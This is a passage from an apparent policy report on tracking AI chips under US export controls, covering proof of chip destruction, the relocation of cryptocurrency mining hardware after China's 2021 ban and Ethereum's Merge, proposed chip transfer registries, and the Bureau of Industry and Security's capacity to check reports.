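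On a literal reading of the November 2026 rule, handing H100s to a local recycler for shredding could require a license in the five countries where local resales now need one, because the transfer changes both the end user and the end use. BIS could avoid this by exempting transfers for destruction, provided someone proves the chips were destroyed.

### What would prove that a chip is gone?

A certificate of destruction is a disposal company's own statement that it destroyed what a customer paid it to destroy. That is often good enough for an old drive, because the drive is worth little and the company risks its reputation if data leaks. But the company may earn a few dollars for shredding a working accelerator and thousands for selling it, and a dishonest company can collect both by shredding something else in its place. Adding serial numbers to the certificate doesn't help much, because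 the company can copy them from the customer's inventory.

An outside inspector would want to know that the right chips went into the destruction machine, that nobody swapped them on the way, and that the machine broke the silicon. The inspector should start with a list of serial numbers that the recycler didn't write, such as the integrator's build record. The inspector can then use attestation to confirm the identity of working data-center GPUs shortly before they are destroyed. If the recycler had replaced 5% of 800 modules with fakes, testing about 60 chosen at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one fake.

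A dead chip cannot perform attestation, so an inspector has to compare its labels and package markings with production data. A skilled forger might get a fake past this check. The danger is smaller if the chip really is dead, but someone other than the recycler should have tested it to confirm that.

The modules should stay in the inspector's sight or in a sealed container from the test until they are shredded. An H100's processor die is nearly 3 centimeters wide, so a shredder that lets through only pieces smaller than 2 centimeters can't leave one whole. Pieces that size are large by the standards of data destruction. In their draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against shredding for all but the least sensitive data, because a small fragment of modern storage can hold so much. A processor is easier to destroy, and drilling through each die in front of a witness would also work. Drilling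 800 modules at one minute each would take about 13 hours.

Weighing the fragments can help verify a whole load, but it is a weak check on individual parts. If a module weighs 2 kilograms, removing one from each 130-kilogram server reduces the total weight by only about 1.5%, and someone could make up the difference with scrap metal.

| Evidence | What it supports | How a dishonest recycler could defeat it |
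|---|---|---|
| Certificate for a whole lot | The recycler claims to have destroyed the lot | Write it without destroying anything |
| Certificate listing serial numbers | The claim matches the customer's list | Copy the list |
| Video of the shredding | The recycler shredded something | Shred empty boards or old, cheap GPUs |
| Weight of the fragments | Roughly the right amount of material went in | Add other scrap |
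| Identity test, unbroken custody and witnessed shredding | Those particular chips no longer work | Bribe or deceive the witness |

Arms control offers a precedent for verifying destruction without relying on the owner's word. Under the START treaty, the United States cut up B-52 bombers in the Arizona desert and left the pieces in the open for 90 days so that Russian satellites could see them. Satellites can't identify GPUs, but a manufacturer could detect some that return to use. If Nvidia kept a list of chips reported destroyed, a later warranty claim or attestation request for one of them would show that its destruction certificate was false. Nvidia would still miss chips whose buyers never made such a request.

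## What does the resale of cryptocurrency mining hardware show?

Cryptocurrency mining hardware has gone through two sudden worldwide sell-offs, something that has not yet happened to AI chips. Miners earn new coins by using computers to solve a numerical puzzle before other miners do. Bitcoin miners use specialized machines with chips that can only mine, while Ethereum miners mostly used ordinary GPUs. China banned mining in 2021, so owners there had to move, sell or hide their machines. Ethereum stopped using miners in September 2022, and the owners of millions of GPUs lost their main source of income from them.

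### China's ban in 2021

On May 21, 2021, a committee of China's State Council promised to crack down on Bitcoin mining. Within a month, the four provinces with about 90% of the country's mining had ordered it to stop, according to *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026). The combined speed of all Bitcoin miners fell to 57 exahashes (billion billion calculations) a second on June 27. By December 21 it had risen to 194, almost its level before the ban, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

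Researchers at Cambridge also estimated each country's share. China's figure for April 2021 comes from data that Cambridge Judge Business School released that summer. The other 2021 figures come from *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021), and the January 2022 figures come from the 2022 Cambridge article.

| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21.1% |
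| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11% | 4.7% |

The zero for China is hard to believe. Cambridge got its data from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the income. The pools could locate miners only by their internet addresses, which miners can disguise. In September 2021, China's reported share jumped from nothing to 22%. Cambridge Judge Business School doubts that anyone could have found or built hidden sites on that scale in a month, and thinks many Chinese miners had kept running behind foreign proxy servers. In August, Ireland and Germany reportedly had 9% of the world's mining between them, though Rauchs knew of little or none there. Some of the growth shown in the table for other countries may therefore come from Chinese machines with false addresses.

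Bitcoin mining continued in China after the 2021 ban, and the country accounted for 14% of the world total in late October 2025, according to industry data in LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*. That year, industry sources told TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) that brokers and distributors were shipping batches of machines to mines in Xinjiang. Those shipments resemble AI chip smuggling more closely than the 2021 exodus does, because dealers were sending hardware to a place where the rules forbade it.

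The best count of machines, from a Financial Times investigation, covers fourteen of the largest mining companies and leaves out smaller owners. These companies moved more than two million machines out of China within about five months, mostly to the United States, Canada, Kazakhstan and Russia, fDi Intelligence reports. Another 700,000 sat in storage because they were faulty or not worth the cost of shipping, according to Mott's *China's Crypto Miners Sent Rigs to US, Canada, Russia*.

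The recovery in hashrate overstates how fast the old machines moved, because new ones were starting up too. A vice president of BIT Mining, which operated in China, said that foreign buyers had been receiving powerful machines they ordered early in the year (Fortune's *That Bitcoin ‘hash crash’ that happened when China cracked down on mining?* (2021)). George and colleagues found that US imports of mining machines rose 58% relative to similar products after the ban, but they attribute this to growing American demand as well as the disposal of idle Chinese equipment. Mott says that the United States received fewer of the machines that left China than Russia did, even though the US share of mining grew far more than Russia's.

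### Trucks, hosts and Telegram

Some owners moved their machines within days. Forkast, a digital asset news site, reported that BIT Mining lost its power supply on June 19 and soon had its first 320 machines in Kazakhstan, with 2,600 more due by July 1.

The geographer Hugo Estecahandy spent three months in Kazakhstan in 2023 interviewing people in the trade. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (Estecahandy, 2023) describes trucks full of mining machines crossing the border from China. Many owners needed a hosting company, which supplies space and electricity for other people's hardware. The head of sales at one large host was getting dozens of calls a day from China. Owners who preferred to sell could use Telegram channels or dealers. One dealer, Arman, who runs an import and resale company in Astana, recalled taking in "a huge amount" of machines and quickly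 finding buyers. Estecahandy considers it impossible to establish how many machines Kazakhstan received.

In one interview, a Kazakh entrepreneur described declaring several small mining farms to the authorities in 2021 in order to pay the proper electricity tax. Soon afterward, the power company arrived with police officers and told the entrepreneur to shut down. One officer explained that they had found the site because of the declaration. Undeclared farms that the entrepreneur knew of kept running. This is a single account, but anyone asked to register hardware could conclude from it that reporting makes them more likely to be shut down.

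Even without a register, the government eventually found many of the others. Kazakhstan's electricity use rose 8% in 2021, compared with the usual 1% to 2%, and a blackout hit the south of the country in January 2022. By mid-March the authorities had announced the closure of 106 mining farms, 51 of them by force. Many of the machines had been in the country for less than a year when their owners had to find another place for them.

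Freight for mining equipment was cheap. DSHR's Blog (2021) quotes a report of a Chinese logistics company shipping 3,000 kilograms of it to an unnamed buyer in Maryland for $9.37 a kilogram. finews.asia's *Chinese Bitcoin Mining Exodus to U.S. Continues* puts the load at about 200 machines, which works out to about 15 kilograms and $140 in freight per machine.

Bit Digital, a mining company listed on the Nasdaq exchange, published enough figures to trace its fleet. At the end of April 2021 it had 35,090 machines in Sichuan, Xinjiang and Yunnan. In the second quarter it shipped 14,500 to the United States and sold about 11,000 that were too inefficient or too fragile to be worth moving, according to The Block's *BIT Digital is migrating 14,500 bitcoin miners to the US*. That should have left 9,590, and the company reported about 9,500. By the end of September it had none in China. So a listed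 company could account almost exactly for the total number of machines it owned, but its reports no longer covered the 11,000 it sold. It sold them into a market that its chief executive described as flooded, according to Blockworks' *Bit Digital Cashes in on Chinese Mining Exodus*.

No government tracked individual mining machines. The machines generally needed no export license, so officials had no reason to ask for serial numbers. Researchers who want to reconstruct the trade have to use customs totals. *What Drives Crypto Mining?* (Komaromi, Grinberg and colleagues, 2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, relies mainly on two Chinese tariff codes. One begins with 8471.50, the same six digits as the code for Nvidia's 72-GPU rack. The paper's method leaves out second-hand sales and cannot detect most re-exports. About 32% of mainland China's exports under the two codes went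 to Hong Kong, which the paper treats as a transit point.

### Ethereum's GPUs in 2022

In the Merge, on September 15, 2022, Ethereum replaced mining with a system that chooses who checks transactions by how much of the currency they have pledged as collateral. An RTX 3090 gaming card had been earning about $2.80 a day. In one test after the Merge, it earned about $0.65 a day from the most profitable alternative, less than the $0.80 of electricity it used, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* (2022).

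The usual estimate is that 20 million GPUs had been mining Ethereum. Tom's Hardware calculated that the network's speed would have required 9.5 million RTX 3080s, then roughly doubled that number because many miners used older, slower cards. Harper's *How Will the Ethereum Merge to Proof-of-Stake Impact the GPU Market?* valued the hardware at $7.19 billion, or about $360 a card if there were 20 million. That is a believable average for a mixture of used cards, but the true number of cards could be several million higher or lower.

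Manufacturers' sales figures would have been a poor substitute, because most miners used cards sold for other purposes, such as gaming. Nvidia reported $526 million in sales of GPUs made specifically for mining. *Ethereum Emissions* (2021) estimates that these could do 28 trillion calculations a second. That is about 3% of the Ethereum network's speed just before the Merge, so a register of mining products would have missed nearly all of the hardware.

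The RTX 3070, 3080 and 3090 each lost about 60% of their price between August 2021 and August 2022, before the Merge, according to Harper's figures. Miners had known for years that the change was coming, and many sold early. But mining income was also falling, the pandemic chip shortage was easing, and Nvidia was about to release faster cards, so no one can say how much of the drop came from used mining cards. Still, the drop shows that a wave of resale can begin months before the event that causes it.

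Some miners switched to other coins. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023) measured the hashrates of coins that GPUs can mine. At the peak, at least 41% of Ethereum's computing power had moved to these coins. At least 12% was still mining them more than five months later, though mining paid about an eighth as much as before. George and colleagues estimate that about 30% moved immediately, but their total includes Litecoin and Dogecoin, which are mined mainly with specialized machines. Without those two coins, the estimate would be about 22%.

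If 12% of 20 million cards were still mining in March 2023, more than 17 million had stopped. Their owners sold them, stored them, used them for gaming or rented them out, but there is no record of how many did each. The Merge also provides little evidence about movement between countries, because it didn't force anyone to leave a country.

### How far does the comparison with AI chips hold?

Freight would be even less of an obstacle for AI hardware. An eight-GPU server that weighs 130 kilograms and costs $281,000 is worth about $2,200 a kilogram. Shipping it at the Maryland rate would cost about $1,200, or 0.4% of its price. Mining companies left old machines behind because moving them cost too much, but shipping costs would rarely be a reason to abandon a working H100.

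Ordinary freight companies could also handle the volume of smuggled AI chips. They carried two million mining machines out of China in a few months, or 30,000 tonnes at 15 kilograms per machine. The 140,000 smuggled chips in Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for 2024 would weigh about 2,300 tonnes, one-thirteenth as much, if they all traveled in eight-GPU servers.

Finding somewhere to run the hardware was harder than moving it. BitRiver, a Russian company hosting 200,000 machines from China, told the Financial Times that the market was now short of space, not equipment. George and colleagues estimate that the ban cut electricity use in the four Chinese provinces by 4,679 gigawatt-hours a month, equivalent to a constant 6.4 gigawatts, or enough for nearly five million H100s in servers. Mining machines can run in a shipping container with fans and a modest internet connection, and a student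 in Almaty told Estecahandy about an apartment with two bedrooms full of them. AI servers draw about 10 kilowatts each and need better cooling and faster networks, especially for training. A large stock of them would therefore probably move more slowly than the mining machines did, unless the buyer had a data center ready.

Ownership of AI chips is also more concentrated, with five companies owning most of the world's AI computing capacity. If many used AI chips suddenly came up for sale, the decisions to sell would probably come from a few dozen companies, so the first resale would be easier to see than the sales of millions of Ethereum miners. After that, the chips would pass to brokers and small buyers much like those in the mining trade.

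Export licensing changes people's behavior as well as their filings. Mining companies announced their moves to shareholders, and hosting companies advertised for customers. Someone diverting H100s has to hide the move. This makes diversion slower and more expensive, but it also leaves researchers without most of the kinds of evidence they had about mining in 2021.

The biggest difference is that a mining network reveals its own total computing power. Each block of transactions records how difficult its puzzle was, so anyone can estimate the hashrate from public data:

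hashrate ≈ total difficulty of the blocks found in the past hour ÷ 3,600

Bitcoin's total computing power can be estimated from how often blocks are found and their difficulty, which is the average number of calculations needed to find one. When Chinese miners switched off in June 2021, the total fell by 38%, and researchers could compare that drop with China's estimated share. AI computing has no such total, so no public figure would change if 1,000 H100s were switched off in Johor and restarted six weeks later in Shenzhen.

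Even with a public total, Cambridge recorded no mining in China for two months when there was probably a good deal. The precedent is therefore strong evidence that a large stock of computing hardware can change countries within half a year without anyone tracking individual machines. It is weak evidence of how many AI chips have been diverted, or of how quickly smugglers could move them past license checks.

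### From mining sites to AI data centers

Several mining companies now house AI hardware. CoreWeave, the neocloud that borrowed against its H100s in 2023, began as an Ethereum miner. Two other large miners, Hut 8 and HIVE, switched their GPUs to AI and other heavy computing after the Merge. Kiffer and colleagues note that both were reporting major losses at the time.

Bitcoin machines can't run AI models, so Bitcoin miners moving into AI are reusing their sites, particularly the land and grid connections. Ansari (2026) names IREN, Riot Platforms, Core Scientific, HIVE, Cipher Digital and TeraWulf among the publicly traded companies making the change as Bitcoin prices fell. Sandmark's *Three Bitcoin Miners Control Two-Thirds of Sector's AI Deals* gives contracted capacity for six companies, led by Applied Digital with 1,410 megawatts, Hut 8 with 949 and TeraWulf with 839. The six total about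 4,800 megawatts, which could run roughly 2.6 million Blackwell GPUs. Anthropic has signed a $19 billion lease with TeraWulf.

By August 2026, listed miners had announced more than $114 billion in long-term AI and similar contracts but had built and switched on only about a quarter of the leased capacity, according to *Bitcoin Miners Have Signed $114bn of AI Leases* (Bizouati-Kennedy, 2026). Miners can reuse their power connections for AI more easily than their buildings.

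The hosting business also carries over to AI hardware. A company that housed other people's mining machines already knows how to bill for power and control access to a site, and as a colocation landlord it may have no more need than before to record serial numbers. There is less evidence that the brokers' business does. Their freight and customs contacts would be just as useful for AI servers, but they would need a new supplier, and authorized sellers of Nvidia hardware are supposed to check who is buying.

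## What would a duty to report every transfer require?

Since 2023, researchers have proposed several versions of a duty to report chip transfers. Most include a database of chips and require holders to keep it current. The proposals differ on who should report, how soon, and what should happen to a holder who fails to report.

### From a registry to a draft treaty

CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) proposed a central registry of exported chips and their owners. Owners would have to report any chip they resold, destroyed or lost. BIS could collect the data through a new license with a "presumption of approval", so exporters would have to supply information but would rarely lose a sale. Every two weeks, BIS would inspect a random sample of registered chips at short notice. CNAS estimated that about a million controlled chips had been exported by then. If 10,000 of them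 had disappeared, about 460 inspections a year would give BIS a 90% chance of noticing within six months.

The inspections would work only if the entries were current. If owners had sold 5% of the chips without updating the registry, about 23 of the 460 requests would go to companies that no longer had the chip. BIS would have to investigate each case to find out whether the chip had been smuggled or the paperwork was late.

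The notification rule that Grunewald and Fist proposed in 2025 is leaner, and BIS could adopt it with its existing budget and powers. They drafted it as a new section of part 743 and modeled it on the rule for thermal cameras. Once more than 100 items under 4A090 had changed owner or address within three months, the previous owner would send BIS a spreadsheet by the last day of the following month. Their main text gives the deadline as "within a month", but a report on a July 1 sale would not be due until August 31. The Malaysian shell company that bought 2,400 H100s kept them in the country for only weeks, so BIS might have learned of their arrival only after they had left for China.

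The draft covers some changes that the licensing rules miss. It counts a move between two foreign buildings of the same company, and it may count the purchase of a whole company. But it doesn't count leases and loans as changes of ownership. If a finance company took back 200 servers from one operator and leased them to another in the same building, nobody would have to notify BIS, even though the new end user makes this an in-country transfer.

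*Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (Cheng, 2024), from the research group Convergence Analysis, treats registration at manufacture and the reporting of later transfers as separate tasks. Registration looked easy because Nvidia and AMD had over 95% of the market, so only two or three American companies would have to comply. Requiring reports of transfers between two foreign companies looked much harder. Convergence Analysis found no US precedent for it and expected allies to object to American overreach and surveillance. Allies could still object, but the argument about precedent has weakened since then. A 2024 reporting duty for advanced transistor technology covers some reexports and in-country transfers, and the November 2026 rule makes one exemption depend on reports that can include local sales in Singapore.

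Academic proposals would track each chip for its whole life. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests adding a physical identifier to every AI chip during production and having producers, sellers and resellers report transfers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would start with reports from as few as six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Those six could provide a good list of new chips but very little information about the resellers that smugglers buy from. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would let governments enforce the registry by cutting off firmware updates, cloud services and even electricity to holders that don't comply.

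The strictest version of this duty is in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Governments would have to give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, at home or abroad, and wait for an international body to approve it. Broken chips would count as working until that body certified their destruction, and nobody could salvage or resell their parts without permission. These rules would cover the boards that workshops now buy as scrap. They would also complicate repairs, because operators can't give two weeks' notice of a failure. At the return rates estimated earlier, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs might need one to nine approvals a day for repairs alone.

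The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would impose a narrower duty. According to Legis1, license holders would have to report a chip that ended up somewhere other than its intended location, or signs of tampering with its security features. An ordinary authorized resale would not trigger a report. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on March 26, 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026), by a vote of 42 to 0 (*UNANIMOUS*, a release from Representative Bill Huizenga's office). It was still a bill on July 15, and *Tech* (2026), an article posted by Senator Banks's office, reported that it was likely to be added to the Senate's annual defense bill.

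| Proposal | Who reports | Trigger | Threshold | Deadline | Penalty or other consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2023 | Chip owner | Resale, destruction or loss | Possible exemption for purchases of 8 chips or fewer | None set | After a failed inspection: investigation, site check or temporary ban on dealing in US goods |
| Convergence Analysis, 2024 | Chip vendors, then companies that transfer chips | Manufacture, then each transfer | High-end AI chips | None in its summary | Removal from American supply chains |
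| Grunewald and Fist, 2025 | Owner before the transfer | Change of owner or address involving a foreign place or company | More than 100 items under 4A090 in three months | End of the following month | Penalties under the EAR, Entity List, loss of supply |
| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | Producers, sellers and resellers | Each transfer, from factory to destruction | State-of-the-art AI chips | None set | Last recorded holder is responsible for diversion |
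| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Makers, then holders | Manufacture, then each transfer | AI chips above a performance limit | None set | Seizure, loss of supplies and services |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Governments | Any planned transfer | None for transfers | 14 days beforehand | No transfer without approval |

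### What each report should contain

The 2025 draft is the only one of these proposals detailed enough to check field by field.

| Field | In the 2025 draft? | Why a register needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | Yes, the most tamper-resistant one that an inspector can read | To match the entry to the hardware |
| Identifier in the silicon, and the server's serial number | Not separately | To follow a chip to a new board and find it in a rack |
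| Sender and receiver | New owner by name; the old owner files the report | To know who must answer for the chip |
| Old and new address | New address only | To subtract the chip from the right site |
| Date | Expected start and completion | To notice shipments that never arrive |
| Reason | No | To tell a sale from a repair or a move |
| Link to another chip's entry | No | To pair a failed module with its replacement |

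The report should give the actual dates, since the draft lets the owner file it weeks after the transfer, when they are already known.

The draft also has a field for chips that their owner has declared lost, but neither loss nor destruction alone requires a report. When a chip is stolen, its address changes, but the owner doesn't know the new address and is still the legal owner. CNAS's earlier proposal made both loss and destruction reportable.

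Repair, rework and destruction each need their own type of entry. A repair entry would give the serial numbers of the failed module and its replacement, so the site's total stays the same and the list stays correct. For rework, the workshop would close the old board's number and enter the new board's number under the same silicon identifier. A destruction entry would name the recycler and any witness, and would stay provisional until someone other than the owner confirmed it.

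### Why the sender and the receiver should both report

If only the sender reports, as in the 2025 draft, a data center can remove 256 GPUs from its account by naming a buyer that knows nothing about the transfer. A buyer that wants to stay hidden will not report if the duty falls only on the receiver. If both companies report, BIS can look for transfers that only one of them has declared. It can also compare the dates and ask about unusual delays, such as a truck taking three weeks to cross Johor.

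*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that the last recorded holder answer for a missing chip. Under that rule, the sender should remain the recorded holder until the receiver confirms delivery. The sender would then have a strong reason to press a slow buyer for confirmation, and the buyer would have a reason to count the chips before accepting responsibility for them. Investigators would also no longer have to prove what the seller knew, which present law usually requires.

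But last-holder liability is weakest against shell companies. The company that bought the 2,400 H100s in Malaysia could have confirmed delivery, accepted responsibility for $120 million of hardware and then shut down. Its supplier, holding a valid confirmation, would not have been liable. The rule could therefore add to the seller's existing duty to investigate suspicious buyers, but would be a poor substitute for it. It would also be harsh on a company whose chips were stolen. Excusing holders who promptly report a theft would be fairer, but it would give dishonest ones a reason to invent thefts.

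### When the ledger doesn't balance

Suppose a data center in Malaysia receives 1,024 GPUs in 128 eight-GPU servers. Over the next two years it sells some servers, scraps a few and has five modules replaced.

| Entry | Change | GPUs that should be on site | Who else could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | +1,024 | 1,024 | Seller |
| Transferred to another company | −256 | 768 | Buyer |
| Scrapped | −32 | 736 | Recycler |
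| Sent for repair | −5 | 731 | Repair depot |
| Replacements received | +5 | 736 | Repair depot |

An inspector counts 700 GPUs, which leaves a gap of 36. Nuclear inspectors call this gap "material unaccounted for". A plant that processes uranium powder always has some, because no scale is perfectly accurate. GPUs can be counted exactly, so a data center with complete records should have a gap of zero.

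If the inspector counted correctly, at least one entry is wrong or missing, but the gap doesn't prove that anyone sold the GPUs or that they left Malaysia. The operator may have scrapped another four servers, containing 32 GPUs, without recording it, and may still be waiting for replacements for four modules it sent for repair. That would explain all 36, but the GPUs could equally be on their way to Shenzhen.

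The gap equals four and a half servers, so someone must have removed at least four modules individually. Serial numbers would help the inspector more than the size of the gap does. If the operator recorded the five repairs as totals but never updated its list, the inspector would find five unlisted GPUs among the 700 and 41 listed ones missing. The operator should then have to explain each of the 41, starting with the five that the repair depot can confirm.

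A count of 736 would not have proved the operator innocent either, because the operator could have sold the 32 GPUs it listed as scrapped to a broker and the totals would still match. The scrapping entry could be checked only through the recycler's report or a witness to the destruction.

The ledger does narrow the search. Without the ledger, BIS would know at best, from its existing export records, that 1,024 GPUs had gone to this site. Its inspector would have to account for 324 missing GPUs instead of 36, although the operator had already recorded in its books why 288 of them left.

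The 2025 draft wouldn't fix this. It counts items under 4A090, and the 256 GPUs the data center sold were in 32 servers, below the threshold of 100. BIS would get a report when the 128 servers arrived but not when the 32 left, and the gap would still be 324. A threshold for each holder would work better. Any company with more than a certain number of controlled GPUs would register once, then report every arrival and departure, however small.

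### Orders split to stay under the threshold

Under the 100-item threshold, a company could transfer 100 eight-GPU servers every three months, or 3,200 GPUs a year, without reporting any of them. Forty-four companies doing this could move as many chips as Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of the number smuggled in 2024. If BIS counted each 72-GPU rack as one item, one company could move 7,200 unreported GPUs in a quarter, worth about $310 million at the price Indosat paid.

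Their own model of smuggling suggests that many sellers would not need to split orders to avoid reporting. A vendor at the midpoint of the model's ranges sells about 130 chips a month, or about 49 eight-GPU servers a quarter. If it sold the chips as individual 4A090 boards, it would have about 390 items a quarter and would have to report. A threshold based on total computing performance would remove this difference.

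Even that would need care with older hardware. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* points out that 50 A100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each have slightly less computing power than 16 H100s but more than three times the memory, which makes them attractive to someone training a large model in secret. The paper recommends counting memory as well as computing power when deciding which clusters to register.

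The three-month window in the 2025 draft catches the simplest kind of splitting, in which a seller sends 60 servers one week and 60 the next. The draft is less clear about a seller who transfers 40 servers in January, 40 in February and 30 in March. The seller passes the threshold only in March, but reports on January's transfers were due by the end of February. BIS would need to say that crossing the threshold makes the earlier transfers reportable too.

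Splitting an order among several buyers is harder to catch. CNAS noted in 2023 that an existing export rule forbids splitting orders to stay under a value limit, but that smugglers on the buying side could ignore it. Some bank customers similarly break up cash deposits to avoid a report, and US law makes that a crime in itself. A chip rule could also make splitting a crime and add together purchases by companies with common owners, though BIS would still have to find out who the owners were.

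### False reports and foreign owners

A smuggler can lie in a report, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* warns that custody records risk becoming symbolic without routine verification. But a false report is still more useful to an investigator than no report, because it ties a named company to specific serial numbers at an address the investigator can visit. Filing a false report is also an offense, and it may be easier to prove than smuggling because prosecutors need only show that the chips weren't where the company said. Grunewald and Fist would strengthen the reports by having owners include the result of a location check from the chip itself.

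A reporting duty would be harder to enforce against foreign owners. BIS can impose a civil penalty on a foreign reseller on its own authority, but a criminal case needs an indictment and extradition, as Avellar and Grunewald explain. Collecting a fine from a company with no American assets may be impossible. Grunewald and Fist rely instead on BIS's ability to put the company on the Entity List and advise Nvidia and others to stop supplying it. That should deter a distributor in Singapore that hopes to sell next year's chips, but it will not deter a company set up for a single order.

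The reporting duty would be easier to enforce if buyers agreed to it before receiving the chips. CNAS's 2023 idea of attaching reports to a license seemed burdensome when most sales in Southeast Asia needed no license. Many have needed one since November 19, 2026, so BIS could approve a license only if the buyer agrees to report resales. This condition would cover new shipments in five countries, but it wouldn't bind a company that later bought the chips without a license.

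### Chips sold before the rule began

The 2025 draft applies to "exports made on or after" a date that BIS would fill in. On a narrow reading, an H100 exported in 2023 and resold in Thailand in 2028 would never enter the database. BIS could avoid this by applying the duty to any transfer after the starting date, regardless of when the chip was first exported.

Transfer reports would still leave out any chip that stays where it is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends first locating existing chips through owners' declarations and physical inspections, then monitoring them. For export controls, this would mean a one-time declaration by every large holder. Owners with clean invoices would mostly comply, but someone who bought servers from a dubious broker might expect a declaration to bring an investigation, as it did for the Kazakh miner whose tax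 declaration led the police to the site.

A limited amnesty for holders who declare in time could bring some of these chips onto the register, though it would also forgive some people who knew what they were buying. A declaration that misses some chips would still have some value, because once most honest owners have registered, an unregistered H100 that turns up in a sale or a warranty claim is much more suspicious than it would be today.

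### The industry's case

From a chip company's point of view, a transfer register burdens the wrong people. Most of the company's customers are lawful businesses that want to install servers quickly and sell them when they are done. They would have to tell a foreign government where their most expensive equipment is and whom they trade with, while smugglers would file nothing. The manufacturer would face complaints and might lose customers to foreign rivals, although it no longer owns the chips and has no right to see a later buyer's records.

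The industry can also point to its voluntary measures. According to Grunewald and Fist, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, has highlighted that some companies verify customers' addresses, audit distributors' sales and forbid resale by contract. The researchers consider these steps helpful but insufficient, because most smuggling probably happens after distributors have sold the chips. A manufacturer's contracts have the least effect at that stage, which is a fair reason for a public rule. Reporting could still drive customers away, depending on how good the rival chips are and how much the reports reveal.

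Companies may also suspect that the register is a first step toward limits on their computing power, which some supporters of the register want. Convergence Analysis expects little direct harm to innovation because registration restricts nothing by itself, but it also says that a register would make such limits more feasible.

BIS could protect commercial secrecy if it designed the reporting system to do so from the start. A buyer could enter a chip's serial number and learn only whether the seller is the registered holder, so a broker could keep its supplier's name private. The 2025 draft instead has companies email BIS spreadsheets of serial numbers, owners and addresses, and a thief who obtained a few of those emails would know where to find millions of dollars' worth of GPUs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests limiting the duty to certain chips or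 volumes to protect individuals' privacy.

Grunewald and Fist expect the burden to be minor, since large sellers already track most of the information and small ones could report by hand. This is probably right for sellers that have a list of serial numbers. But a small reseller that buys 30 used servers without such a list would have to identify 240 GPUs. At two minutes per GPU, opening the cases and reading the labels would take a full working day, and the reseller could be penalized for a mistake. CNAS's suggested exemption for purchases of eight chips or fewer would cover a university that buys a single server, but not this reseller. The easiest remedy would be to require the first seller to provide a file of serial numbers with every server, which later owners would only have to forward.

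## Who could check the reports, and at what cost?

BIS is the obvious agency to check transfer reports, because it would receive them and already holds the license applications and export filings to compare them with. Its budget has grown, but it has few staff in the places where chips tend to go missing.

### What BIS has to work with

Grunewald and Fist put the budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) at $191 million in mid-2025. The agency's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) asked for $303 million and 830 positions, with most of the increase for more enforcement agents at home and more than twice as many export control officers abroad. Congress added $44 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee, bringing the total to about $235 million. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes this as a 23% increase,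 with several million dollars set aside for semiconductor enforcement. Congress added about two-fifths of the increase BIS had requested, so the plan to double the number of officers abroad may have to wait.

For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the White House requested $450 million for BIS. The House Appropriations Committee voted 32–28 in May for a bill that includes the full amount, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill would provide $414.2 million, according to its *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Congress has enacted neither bill, only a stopgap that holds most programs at fiscal 2026 levels through December 11, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. BIS has therefore begun enforcing the November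 chip rule with roughly the previous year's budget.

According to Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, BIS has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. That region includes four of the five countries where the November rule now requires licenses. Grunewald thinks very few of BIS's end-use checks are routine checks on AI chips.

Avellar and Grunewald also describe BIS's technology as outdated, and the inspector general found that the agency's case system could not send reminders about overdue checks. If companies emailed spreadsheets of transfers, staff would have one more set of files to match by hand. Avellar and Grunewald propose an online platform where companies would upload their documents and language models would do much of the first review. Software could easily detect that a seller reported 256 GPUs and the buyer 248, but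 an official would still have to find out why.

### Following a chip through its paperwork

Document tracing is the cheapest way to test a report, because nobody has to visit a data center. Avellar and Grunewald describe the checks on authorization, shipping and arrival. With a transfer register, the whole process could go like this:

1. The auditor draws a random sample of serial numbers from a list the seller did not prepare, such as the manufacturer's production data.
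2. For each chip, the auditor collects the license, purchase order, invoice, end-user statement and export filing. The filing has a transaction number, which proves that the Automated Export System accepted it. The parties, quantities and destinations should agree across all these papers.
3. The auditor compares them with the waybill and the carrier's tracking data, to see whether the goods went where the seller said.
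4. The receiving warehouse's intake report and inventory log should show that the same quantity arrived, ideally with the same serial numbers.
5. The auditor repeats the process for each later sale and compares the last holder with the latest transfer report.
6. The companies involved explain any differences, and BIS investigates if their explanations are poor.

Avellar and Grunewald rate tracing "low," meaning that a moderately resourced adversary acting alone could defeat it. Forged papers can agree with each other, especially if one company wrote most of them. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) makes a similar point about end-use certificates and letters of assurance, which are only a buyer's statements about itself. The carrier's records are better evidence because the carrier usually has no stake in the sale.

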